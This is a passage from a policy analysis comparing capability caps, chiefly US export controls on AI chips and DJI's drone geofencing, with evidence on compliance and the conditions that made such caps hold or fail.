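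DeepSeek is also the best-known evidence against the controls. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in less than two months, and V3 performed close to the best American models of the time. But the H800 was legal to export until the 2023 revision, so V3 shows that the first threshold was badly placed, not that Chinese developers can do without American chips.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is unclear by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for 68 clusters of the size DeepSeek used for V3, but the range is too wide to tell whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers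 Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an ongoing investigation into the possible diversion of chips through Singapore.

Nvidia argues that the controls also helped its Chinese competitors by protecting their home market. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy American chips has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. However, the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the controls still allowed. The controls can therefore explain only part of the shift to Chinese chips.

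Chinese companies are among the leading AI developers despite the controls. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is consistent with the controls working moderately well or having no effect, since American companies were ahead before the controls began.

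### Delay as a goal

Supporters of the controls can accept all this and still want to keep them. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Even a short lead can be worth having, and even if some chips get through, because it gives armed forces and software maintainers time to prepare for a capability before a rival has it.

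The length of the delay depends on how large the shortage is and how quickly the field moves. If controls reduce a developer's computing power by a factor of *k*, and the combination of new chips and better methods multiplies what it can do by *g* each year, then

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

Suppose a developer can still get a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have, through smuggling, renting and domestic production, so *k* is 4. If its stock of chips doubles every year and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result, *g* is also 4 and the delay is one year. If the stock instead triples every year and better methods cut the computing needed to a third, *g* is 9 and the delay falls to about seven and a half months. The same shortage causes a shorter delay when progress is faster, although defenders may also do more in each month.

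This calculation assumes that the developer is limited by computing power, which needs evidence. One test is whether the gap between American and Chinese models widened after October 2022, allowing a year or two for developers to use up the chips they already had. Another is whether Chinese developers with access to foreign data centres consistently released comparable models several months before those without. If they did, and the companies had similar staff and funding, the shortage of chips would probably be the reason. Records of postponed training runs would be more direct evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

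During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that its impact became clear when the bloc collapsed and outsiders could see the "woeful state" of its technology. But central planning could also have held back Soviet computing, and there was no similar economy with free access to Western computers to compare it with, so nobody can say how many years of the lag were due to CoCom.

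## Geofencing in consumer drones

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, began programming its drones not to fly near airports and other sensitive places. Governments imposed the limits on exported computers and AI chips, but DJI adopted this one voluntarily, when there were few rules for consumer drones and none required it. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking these flights in the United States and began warning pilots instead.

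A geofenced drone compares its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). If it is in or near one, the app warns the pilot and the drone will not enter.

The defenders here are mainly aeroplane and helicopter crews, and the police and guards who protect places such as prisons. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 921 drone sightings reported in the United States between December 2013 and September 2015. In 158 of them, the drone reportedly came within 200 feet (61 metres) of an aircraft.

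### How DJI's zones worked

DJI could change its map quickly. One of its drones crashed on the White House lawn on 26 January 2015, and two days later Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015) reported that the company was disabling flights over the city. That November, DJI added temporary restrictions, such as around forest fires, and let users unlock some areas after registering a phone number and credit card.

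By 2018 there were four kinds of zone, which Wallace and colleagues describe.

| Zone | What happened when a pilot tried to fly there |
|---|---|
| Warning | The pilot saw a message, and the drone flew normally |
| Enhanced Warning | The drone would not fly until the pilot dismissed the warning in the app |
| Authorization | The drone would not fly until the pilot unlocked the zone with a verified DJI account |
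| Restricted | The drone would not fly unless DJI itself unlocked the zone |

DJI's Authorization Zones were trigger thresholds, because pilots could enter them after identifying themselves. Its Restricted Zones were close to a ceiling, though DJI granted exceptions case by case.

Around an airport, the Restricted Zone was a circle in which the drone could not take off or fly. Outside the circle, DJI limited the drone's height. The limit started at 20 metres and rose at an angle of 15 degrees for up to a mile. At *d* metres from the circle, the greatest height in metres was

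$$h = 20 + d \tan 15^\circ \approx 20 + 0.27d$$

About 380 metres from the circle, this limit reached 122 metres (400 feet), the usual legal maximum for small drones in the United States. Further out, a pilot could fly above the legal maximum without reaching the geofence's limit. DJI also capped the height of all its drones at 500 metres everywhere, about four times the legal maximum. In 2018 it redesigned the airport zones, partly on the recommendation of AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

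### One company's market share

A voluntary limit covers only the products of the company that adopts it. Gates's *How a DJI Ban Could Impact the Drone Industry* puts DJI's share of the world drone market at about 70% in 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* gives a higher figure for the US, from research funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But that research relied on a signal that drones broadcast, which many home-built drones may not send. Gates also cites data from the detection company Dedrone: DJI made 83% of the drones it detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025, and about 10% were home-built.

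A single company, DJI, could restrict most of the drones in use with a software update, without a law or inspectors. Few regulators have such an effective point of control. DJI's dominance probably also made the limit easier to keep, since customers who disliked it had few comparable drones to switch to.

Geofencing did not cover most of the remaining drones. The American company 3D Robotics introduced a geofencing feature in November 2015, but other manufacturers did not follow DJI's example. Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones* reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said French and American manufacturers had not implemented no-fly zones and that users could disable DJI's system quite easily. Anyone determined to fly over a prison could therefore buy another brand, build a drone or disable the geofence.

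### Whether the zones kept drones out

Wallace and colleagues placed a receiver on a roof in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in February and March 2018. It picked up the radio link between DJI drones and their controllers, and recorded 258 detections with usable positions. None was in a Restricted Zone and two were in Authorization Zones, but 129, or half, were in Enhanced Warning Zones. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing was effective only if it restricted the flight as well as warning the pilot.

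The study could not show how many pilots would have entered the Restricted Zones if DJI had not blocked them. If 2% of flights would have done so, the chance of finding none in 258 independent flights would be 0.98²⁵⁸, or about 0.5%, which would be strong evidence that the block worked. But the detections came from only 77 drones, and one owner's flights tend to be in the same places. Treating each drone as a single observation raises the chance to 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21%. Also, the pilots who dismissed warnings may have been flying legally.

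A similar study at Daytona Beach, Florida, that May was less favourable to geofencing. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that about 12 of 190 flights (6.3%) were in Restricted Zones and about 14 (7.4%) were in Authorization Zones. The pilots in Restricted Zones may have had unlock codes from DJI, in which case the system worked as intended, or they may have bypassed it. Together, the two studies suggest that firm blocks probably kept some careless pilots out, and that warnings did so much less often.

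### DJI's reasons for removing the blocks

DJI removed the blocks in stages, starting in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany (DJI, 2025). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the United States, on 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map with FAA data and turned its Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones, the type of zone where half of the Tampa detections took place.

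DJI explained its reasons three days later. Its old airport zones followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map, which left pilots unsure where they could fly. Pilots could also get instant approval from LAANC, the FAA's automated system for flights near airports, and then have to wait while DJI reviewed a second application by hand. These delays were a serious problem for emergency services. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for such agencies, includes a sample letter for them to send on headed paper when requesting access.

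These were good reasons to change the system, but DJI could have used the FAA's map and kept the blocks. It could also have tried to arrange automatic unlocking for pilots with FAA approval. The Daytona Beach researchers recommended something similar in 2018, when they suggested that manufacturers match their geofences to the FAA's altitude limits and require unlock codes in certain areas.

DJI also argued that the operator, not the manufacturer, is responsible for obeying the rules. Aviation regulators had endorsed this principle, and none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. An FAA spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the agency does not require geofencing (*DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*). DJI also pointed to Remote ID, which helps the authorities identify drones and find their operators.

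Welsh was probably right that geofencing was "never going to stop a bad actor", but most of the danger to aircraft may come from people who do not know the rules. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the removal and expected it to have the greatest effect among pilots who were less aware of restricted areas. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. According to DroneLife (2016), Schulman had led the development of the 2015 system, so he knew it well but also had a personal stake in its reputation. The Tampa study gives some support to his view.

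DJI answered that similar changes in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but cited no study. A lack of evidence is only weak support for safety unless someone looked for an increase and could have detected one.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned to make the American change months earlier. The first removals, in Europe, came a year before the Commerce Department's notice, which supports DJI's account. US pressure may still have left DJI with less reason to keep a limit that the US government had never required.

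### A limit without a law behind it

DJI's limit may have made a law seem less necessary. In August 2015, drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled. Leswing suggested at the time that the stalled bill might not matter, because the industry seemed to want to solve the problem itself. Kevin Pomfret, a drone lawyer, thought manufacturers were responding to government concern and perhaps hoping to "hold off on draconian legislation".

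If DJI's limit did help to prevent a law, it left the public dependent on a company that could remove the limit without anyone's permission. No legal requirement took its place. A law would have lasted longer and could have covered every manufacturer. But it would not have stopped people from building their own drones, and it might have made the delays for emergency services permanent. A more modest law could have required manufacturers to give notice before removing a safety limit, to give the FAA time to study the likely effect.

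### The collision with a firefighting aircraft

A few days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a Canadian aircraft fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and temporarily grounding it. Moore dates the collision to 8 January, and Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* dates it to 9 January. The blocks were still in place on both dates, so their removal did not cause the collision.

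Reports on the removal cited the collision to show what a drone can do to an aircraft. The collision illustrates the limits of geofencing at least as well. The FAA had restricted flights around the fires, but Moore reports that the aircraft's path that day seems to have stayed outside the restricted area. A geofence that matched the official map might therefore not have stopped the drone. The drone's app also has to be online to receive temporary restrictions.

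The collision also exposed a gap in Remote ID, DJI's preferred alternative. The Verge reported that the drone weighed less than 250 grams and so may not have needed Remote ID. The FBI expected to have to "work backwards through investigative means" to find the pilot.

### Remote ID

Remote ID is a radio signal that gives a drone's identity and position and its operator's location. DJI compares it to a number plate. It strengthens defences without limiting how the drone flies, because it gives the police a better chance of finding the person responsible for misuse. The American requirement took effect in early 2024.

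The best American evidence on Remote ID comes from ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study that the FAA funded and Wallace led. The researchers placed receivers near several airports and collected data from November 2023 to November 2024, before DJI removed its geofencing blocks in the United States. In Terre Haute, Indiana, they identified a suspicious flight that began at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail. A working geofence on the drone could have prevented the flight, but only the Remote ID signal could have helped an officer work out where to look for the pilot.

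The study also suggests that many pilots ignored the rules while DJI's blocks were in place. The researchers found no matching LAANC approval for 744 of the 1,120 flights (66%) detected near three airports in Indiana and Florida. Some of these pilots may have had permission through another procedure, so the true share without approval could be lower than 66%. Drones exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's map in 48% of the flights near Daytona Beach's airport and 26% of those near Terre Haute's.

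Remote ID can deter such flights only if someone receives the signal and acts on it. ASSURE found that the signal's range was short and that air traffic controllers generally had no access to it. Most flights were brief, so the pilot might leave before an officer arrived. Enforcement was rare before Remote ID. Werfelman cites figures showing that the FAA took action against 518 drone operators between June 2007 and May 2018, although it received 6,117 reports of potentially unsafe flights between February 2014 and April 2018 alone.

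The FAA has since punished some offenders to deter others. It revoked one pilot's licence for a flight in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, in September 2025. A few cases like this may deter commercial pilots, who could lose their licences, but they are less likely to influence hobbyists who don't know the rules.

### Detecting and stopping drones

Police can also use equipment that does not depend on Remote ID. In 2017 DJI introduced AeroScope, a receiver that reads the ordinary radio link between DJI drones and their controllers and shows where both are. The Tampa researchers used one. AeroScope detects only DJI drones, but radar and other sensors can detect more kinds. Once police have found a drone, they may be able to jam its radio link, take control of it or destroy it.

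For years the main obstacle was legal. Only federal agencies, such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the Secret Service, had the authority to disable drones (DroneXL, 2025). On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed a defence bill that included the SAFER SKIES Act (Woods Rogers, *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*). The act lets state and local police and prison authorities act against a drone that poses a "credible threat". They must first complete training and get certification from the attorney general (AAAE, *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, 2025).

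Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Justice and Homeland Security departments published the detailed rules on 6 July 2026. Federal grants of $500 million over 2026 and 2027 will help pay for equipment, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*.

These measures can stop deliberate intruders and home-built drones, which DJI's geofence could not. But each installation protects only one place, whereas a geofence could cover every airport on the map at little extra cost. Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the wireless industry's trade association has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider several decisions on counter-drone measures. The association argues that one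 decision contradicts the FCC's interpretation of jamming.

The new powers came 11 months after DJI removed the blocks, and the detailed rules almost 18 months after. Remote ID was in force throughout, but for most of that time local police had no authority to disable a drone they had detected.

### The restriction on new foreign drones

The FCC restricted drones in a different way on 22 December 2025, when it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that the government considers a security risk. New models on the list cannot get the FCC approval they need for import or sale (FCC, 2025). Shops can still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep using the drones they have. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones that the Defense Department had cleared and those that met a "Buy American" standard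 (FCC, 2026).

The law firm Wiley points out in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that the FCC's listing of foreign drones does not depend on their size or performance. The listing is therefore not a performance cap. The FCC can bar a new foreign drone that is geofenced away from airports and approve an American one with no geofencing. The government's stated concerns were attacks, surveillance, data theft and American dependence on foreign suppliers. The listing does little about careless flying near airports, which is a separate problem.

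As DJI's older models wear out, more manufacturers may share the American market. No single company could then restrict most drones with one update, so future geofencing would need a law or an agreement among manufacturers. However, the FAA may find American companies easier to regulate than a Chinese one.

### Sightings before and after the removal

The FAA publishes drone sightings near airports reported by pilots, police and members of the public. The totals below for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief, and the others come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

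| Quarter | Reported sightings | DJI's American blocks |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 382 | In place |
| January–March 2024 | 327 | In place |
| January–March 2025 | 411 | Removed on 13 January |
| April–June 2025 | 617 | Removed |
| July–September 2025 | 532 | Removed |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | Removed |
| January–March 2026 | 320 | Removed |
| April–June 2026 | 601 | Removed |

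Reports rose by 84 (26%) between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they were down by 91, slightly below the 2024 figure, although the blocks were still gone. First-quarter totals can therefore change by this much without any change in geofencing. Reports averaged 155 a month in 2025 (1,864 in total), compared with 147 in 2016 and 188 in the first nine months of 2017, both periods when DJI's blocks were in place. These figures show no large and lasting increase, but a smaller one could easily go undetected.

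Several things other than geofencing affect the number of sightings. People fly more in warm weather, which probably explains most of the 88% rise between the first two quarters of 2026. The number of drones is also growing. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) cites an FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, in addition to 1.87 million recreational ones. More drones should lead to more sightings even if pilots behave as before, though better enforcement should reduce the number. DJI's change also spread gradually, because each pilot had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update.

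Reports of drone sightings are unreliable. In June 2026 a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone while approaching Newark, but investigators found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. Other reports in the data describe drones at 4,000 feet or higher, far above the 500-metre (1,640-foot) cap that DJI had built into its drones. Either these reports were mistaken or DJI's software was not controlling the drones in the normal way, so the airport zones would have made no difference. ASSURE also found that high drone activity in an area did not reliably predict reported sightings there.

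ASSURE said the effect of the removal was unknown, but predicted more flights into protected areas because so many people use DJI's drones. That seems likely, given how often pilots in Tampa continued past warnings. ASSURE's follow-up project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, covers November 2024 to December 2025, which includes the change, but its preliminary findings include no estimate of the effect.

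Recorded flight paths would be better evidence than sightings. Researchers could count flights inside the former Restricted Zones before and after each pilot accepted the update, and use other brands for comparison. They could also compare European countries, because DJI removed the blocks there on different dates. If flights near German airports increased in early 2024 but flights near Finnish airports increased only after June, the removal would be the most likely cause.

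## What separated the caps that worked from those that failed

Nobody has measured whether DJI's geofencing made aircraft safer, and the benefits of most other caps are also unmeasured. Compliance is much easier to measure than benefit, so the table scores the two separately. In the table, a cap "held" if most of the people it targeted stayed below the limit while it was in force. GPS and exported computing each have two rows because their parts had different outcomes.

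| Cap | Did it hold? | Did harm fall? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck speed limiters (Ontario) | Yes, with some tampering | Probably, by a small amount | In force since 2009 |
| Radar detector ban for US trucks | Unknown | Unknown | In force |
| Scanner ban | Partly | Probably a little | In force, but the analogue networks have closed |
| Key-length limits on encryption | Partly | Unknown for spying and crime; users became less safe | Mostly abolished in 2000 |
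| Degraded GPS signal | No | Little sign of it | Ended in 2000 |
| Speed limit on GPS receivers | Unknown | Unknown | In force in a narrower form |
| Speed limits on exported computers | Partly | Unknown | Raised 974-fold in ten years, then replaced |
| Limits on exported AI chips | Partly | Unknown | In force, revised several times |
| Drone geofencing | Mostly | Unknown | DJI removed it in 2024–25 |

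Truck limiters are the only cap with a reasonable measure of harm, because researchers could compare truck drivers with other drivers before and after the rule. Encryption is the only case with good evidence that a cap made some people less safe. "Unknown" does not mean that a cap failed, and the chip controls may be reducing harm a good deal. But because five entries in the third column are unknown, these cases can be used to test what made caps hold, but they support only reasoned guesses about what made harm fall.

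Eight conditions might separate good caps from bad ones. Six mainly affect whether a cap stays effective: few uncapped substitutes, a chokepoint, inspection after sale, a proxy metric that tracks the harm, slow technical progress, and little loss to legitimate users. The other two mainly affect whether the cap is worth having: it does not weaken defenders, and upgrading defences is slow or costly.

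### Substitutes

Ontario's rule covers almost every heavy truck built since 1995 that operates in the province, wherever it is registered, so a haulier cannot avoid it by buying a different new truck. The caps that failed had obvious workarounds. Shops could keep selling old scanners, GPS users could buy a correction service, and laboratories could join ordinary computers into clusters.

The scanner ban is the most useful comparison with the truck limiters. It had a chokepoint, an accurate metric and almost no burden on lawful listeners, but some people still got around it.

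Timing explains part of the difference. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when it is new and nobody can yet see its risks, but hard to change by the time they are clear. The scanner ban came too late for analogue calls but early for digital ones.

Drone geofencing fits this pattern least well. DJI's limit mostly held even though pilots could easily get around it, because careless pilots who have never heard of a rule don't look for a drone that lets them break it. This suggests that substitutes matter most when the people under a cap want to evade it.

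A cap can also hold for years and still encourage the substitutes that later undo it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the government dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 categories that remained controlled with firms that had imported only products in the dropped categories.

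Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the loss, and by that measure the cap worked. But the affected firms also increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, and their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the controlled goods.

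This is some of the best evidence on any export control, but it has two weaknesses. First, the government considered military use and whether other countries sold the products when it chose which 18 to drop, so the two groups of firms might have diverged anyway. Liu and colleagues checked their findings by matching similar firms. Second, the study measures patent applications rather than working products, and it does not show that China's armed forces ended up better equipped than they would have been without the rule.

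Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that American controls adopted in 1999 to keep satellite technology from China strengthened European competitors, and that the US share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The controls may explain only part of that fall, since it is measured from four years before they were adopted. CEPA, a think tank, says that foreign makers of satellites and encryption advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning outside the US arms-export rules. It concludes that the controls reduced American companies' sales without affecting opponents' capabilities. That conclusion is too strong for encryption, because the controls probably did delay its use by ordinary foreign companies and individuals.

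### Chokepoints and inspection

A chokepoint seems to determine how quickly and cheaply a government can impose a cap, but to matter less for how well the cap lasts. DJI could restrict most consumer drones with one software update, and the US government could reach most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips through Nvidia. The Air Force had the most complete chokepoint because it owned every GPS satellite, yet users got round the degraded signal with equipment it did not control. Ontario's limit held even though it depended on thousands of truck owners.

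Governments can create a chokepoint by acting together. The think tank CNAS (2020) judged that controls on dual-use goods still worked reasonably well when many countries applied them. The speed limit on GPS receivers has this advantage because many countries apply it.

Inspection after sale helped enforce Ontario's cap on truck speeds, and tracing helped the US government deal with a few large computers that had reached Russia and China without licences. But inspectors usually check a proxy for performance, and users learn which proxy it is. Plonka and colleagues describe truck drivers who changed the tyre size or gear ratio stored in the engine's computer, so that the truck went faster than 105 km/h while the inspector's reader still showed the legal setting.

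Inspection also needs funding. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1993 that states faced no penalty for failing to enforce the federal ban on radar detectors. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Texas Enforcing Radar Detector Regulations* (2002) reports that Texas used federal money eight years later to buy 101 devices for finding radar detectors, because some truckers still had them in use.

For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that imperfect checks add up. If three independent checks each caught 30% of illegal shipments, together they would catch

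$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

The proposed checks may not be independent, though. Most rely partly on documents or materials from the exporter or the chip's owner, so a good forger might pass all three.

Drone geofencing is again the worst fit, because DJI carried out no inspections. The software enforced the limit during every flight, which works as long as few users know how to change it or want to.

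### Metrics and moving frontiers

The two caps that held best were on truck speed, which is closely related to the damage a truck can do, and on drone position, which is closely related to the danger a drone poses near a runway. Key length and operations per second were much worse proxies for harm, because they did not distinguish a bank's encryption from a smuggler's or an office's computer from a weapons laboratory's. The Hoover Institution similarly suggests that narrow, specialised export lists can delay access to particular technologies but that broad, indirect controls are of doubtful use. The scanner ban fits this pattern least well, since the frequencies a scanner could receive were an almost perfect measure of the harm. A good metric helps officials decide what to ban, but it does nothing about the equipment people already own.

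Trucks and airports change little from one decade to the next, so the limits on them needed little revision. But officials had to keep raising the limits on exported computers and encryption keys. Limits on AI chips have the same problem. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) finds that the chips' computing and memory performance has been growing rapidly.

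Scanners are the exception here too. Mobile phones changed quickly, and the switch to digital calls did more than the ban to end casual eavesdropping. Rapid technical progress weakens a cap when it improves the tool that does the harm, but it can help when it improves the defence.

### Who bears the cost

The caps still in force are the ones that put little burden on lawful users: truck limiters, the radar detector ban, the scanner ban and the speed limit on GPS receivers. The government abolished the encryption limits and the degraded GPS signal, which burdened ordinary users more, and DJI removed its geofences partly because they delayed emergency services. Caps seem more likely to survive politically when they burden lawful users little, even if nobody knows whether they work.

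The AI chip controls fit this pattern worst. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The controls have survived anyway, though in looser form for some chips. A government will probably accept larger losses when it sees the matter as rivalry with another great power.

The cap on encryption is the strongest case for the rule that a cap should not weaken defenders, because it made users easier to rob and spy on. Degrading GPS also supports the rule, since the Air Force had to suspend the practice to avoid hindering its own side in the war against Iraq. The scanner ban fits the rule least well, because it left phone companies free to encrypt calls yet seems to have prevented little eavesdropping. So a cap is likely to do damage if it weakens defenders, but avoiding this isn't enough to make it useful.

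A cap should also be worth more when defences are slow or costly to upgrade, because people need protection while they wait. In 2009 automatic braking was not yet a realistic alternative to truck limiters. Longer encryption keys, by contrast, were ready and cost users almost nothing. Degraded GPS fits this pattern worst, because the military needed years to develop ways of denying the signal in a war zone, which should have made the cap valuable, yet it achieved little.

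Officials do not always reason this way. When FMCSA and NHTSA dropped the American limiter proposal, they argued that the voluntary spread of automatic braking showed the market was moving towards similar goals. In 2016 they had estimated that a 65 mph limit would save lives valued at $716 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even if better brakes halved that benefit, waiting for them to spread would forgo $358 million to $1.2 billion a year.

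### How the conditions affect one another

A chokepoint that depends on one company, as drone geofencing did, lasts only as long as the company is willing to maintain it. A chokepoint that one government controls can last longer, but it gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that America's ability to deny GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The argument fits Galileo well, because Europe went ahead even after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. It fits GLONASS less well, because GLONASS began as a Soviet military system and Russia had its own reasons to want one.

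A chokepoint can also make a metric less effective, because a company that makes most of the controlled product has the engineers and the motive to design products to fit the exact threshold, as Nvidia did after each version of the chip rules. If hundreds of small manufacturers had made the chips, fewer might have been able to do this, but officials would have had far more firms to watch.

A cap that hurts lawful users encourages others to supply substitutes. Boaters and surveyors who wanted better accuracy created a market for GPS corrections, which an enemy could also use. This is probably why the two conditions tend to go together, and it suggests that officials should treat lawful users' frustration as a threat to the cap as well as a drawback.

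Inspection also becomes less useful as the technology advances, because if an inspector arrives three years late, the machine may no longer need a licence.

### Dropping one case at a time

The rough count in the table below shows how much depends on any single case. A score of 1 means yes, ½ means partly and 0 means no. The bottom row adds up how far each condition differs from the "held" column, so a lower total means a better fit. The table leaves out the radar detector ban and the GPS receiver limit because nobody knows whether they held.

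| Case | Held | Few substitutes | Chokepoint | Inspection | Good metric | Slow frontier | Little loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck limiters | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drone geofencing | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Scanners | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Encryption | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computers | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| AI chips | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
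| Degraded GPS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Total difference | | 1½ | 2½ | 2½ | 2 | 2½ | 2 |

Having few substitutes ranks first among the factors, and it still ranks first or ties for first when any one case is left out (counting computers and AI chips as one case). The ranking of the other factors can change a lot when one case is removed. Leaving out degraded GPS moves having a chokepoint from joint last to joint first, and leaving out drones moves inspection from joint last to joint second.

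Even the lead of substitutes over the other conditions is weak evidence. The scores are judgements, and changing one of the scores for substitutes by half a point could produce a tie. A forecaster who ignored all six conditions and answered "partly" every time would also have a total of 1½, because so many caps did partly hold. The better reason to take substitutes seriously is that the cases of scanners, GPS and computers show exactly how people used substitutes to get round the cap.

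### Limits of the evidence

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Encryption, computers and AI chips all had fast-moving frontiers and poor or imperfect metrics, so it is hard to tell which did more to weaken the caps. The cases are also well known, and people tend to remember limits that were fought over, so a cap that worked quietly for decades is less likely to be included.

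Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Canada, and it may not apply elsewhere. FMCSA and NHTSA gave a similar reason for setting aside foreign studies of speed limiters, saying that drivers in other countries take different risks and that their trucks may differ in size and shape.

The largest problem is that nobody can know what would have happened without the cap. The American forecasts for truck limiters show how uncertain this is. According to FleetOwner, an earlier federal report estimated that they would save about 30 lives a year and called their benefits "questionable", while the 2016 proposal put the figure at 63 to 214. Truck traffic had grown in the meantime, but that may not explain the whole difference.

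Export controls are no easier to assess. Merton writes that governments have seldom tested them rigorously in 75 years. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind America's, but it judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet management more. Many of the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold the Soviet Union were sitting unused years later, and 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. An economy that cannot use the technology it has will lag even without controls. Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them.

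Research on the newer controls has only begun. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that there is little evidence on how such controls affect the finances of targeted firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the semiconductor controls. It also cites an argument that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

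Scholars also disagree about how much such history can teach us about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is software with countless civilian uses, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is a physical object with one purpose. Hatz replies that comparing different technologies can still be useful, for example by showing why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other, but warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. An essay from RWTH Aachen, a German university, similarly argues that history offers lessons but no detailed plans to follow.

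That seems right for these seven cases, but they are more useful for showing how a cap can fail than for predicting whether a new one will succeed. For example, a planner who has read about GPS corrections will at least look for a similar workaround.

Vermeer suggests two rival explanations for success: agreement on norms, and physical assets that a government can control. The second fits these cases poorly, because caps on scanners and satellites failed to hold, while limits on encryption software slowed its spread for years. Agreement fits better, since large trucking companies asked for Ontario's speed-limiter rule, whereas software companies fought the encryption limits until those limits ended.

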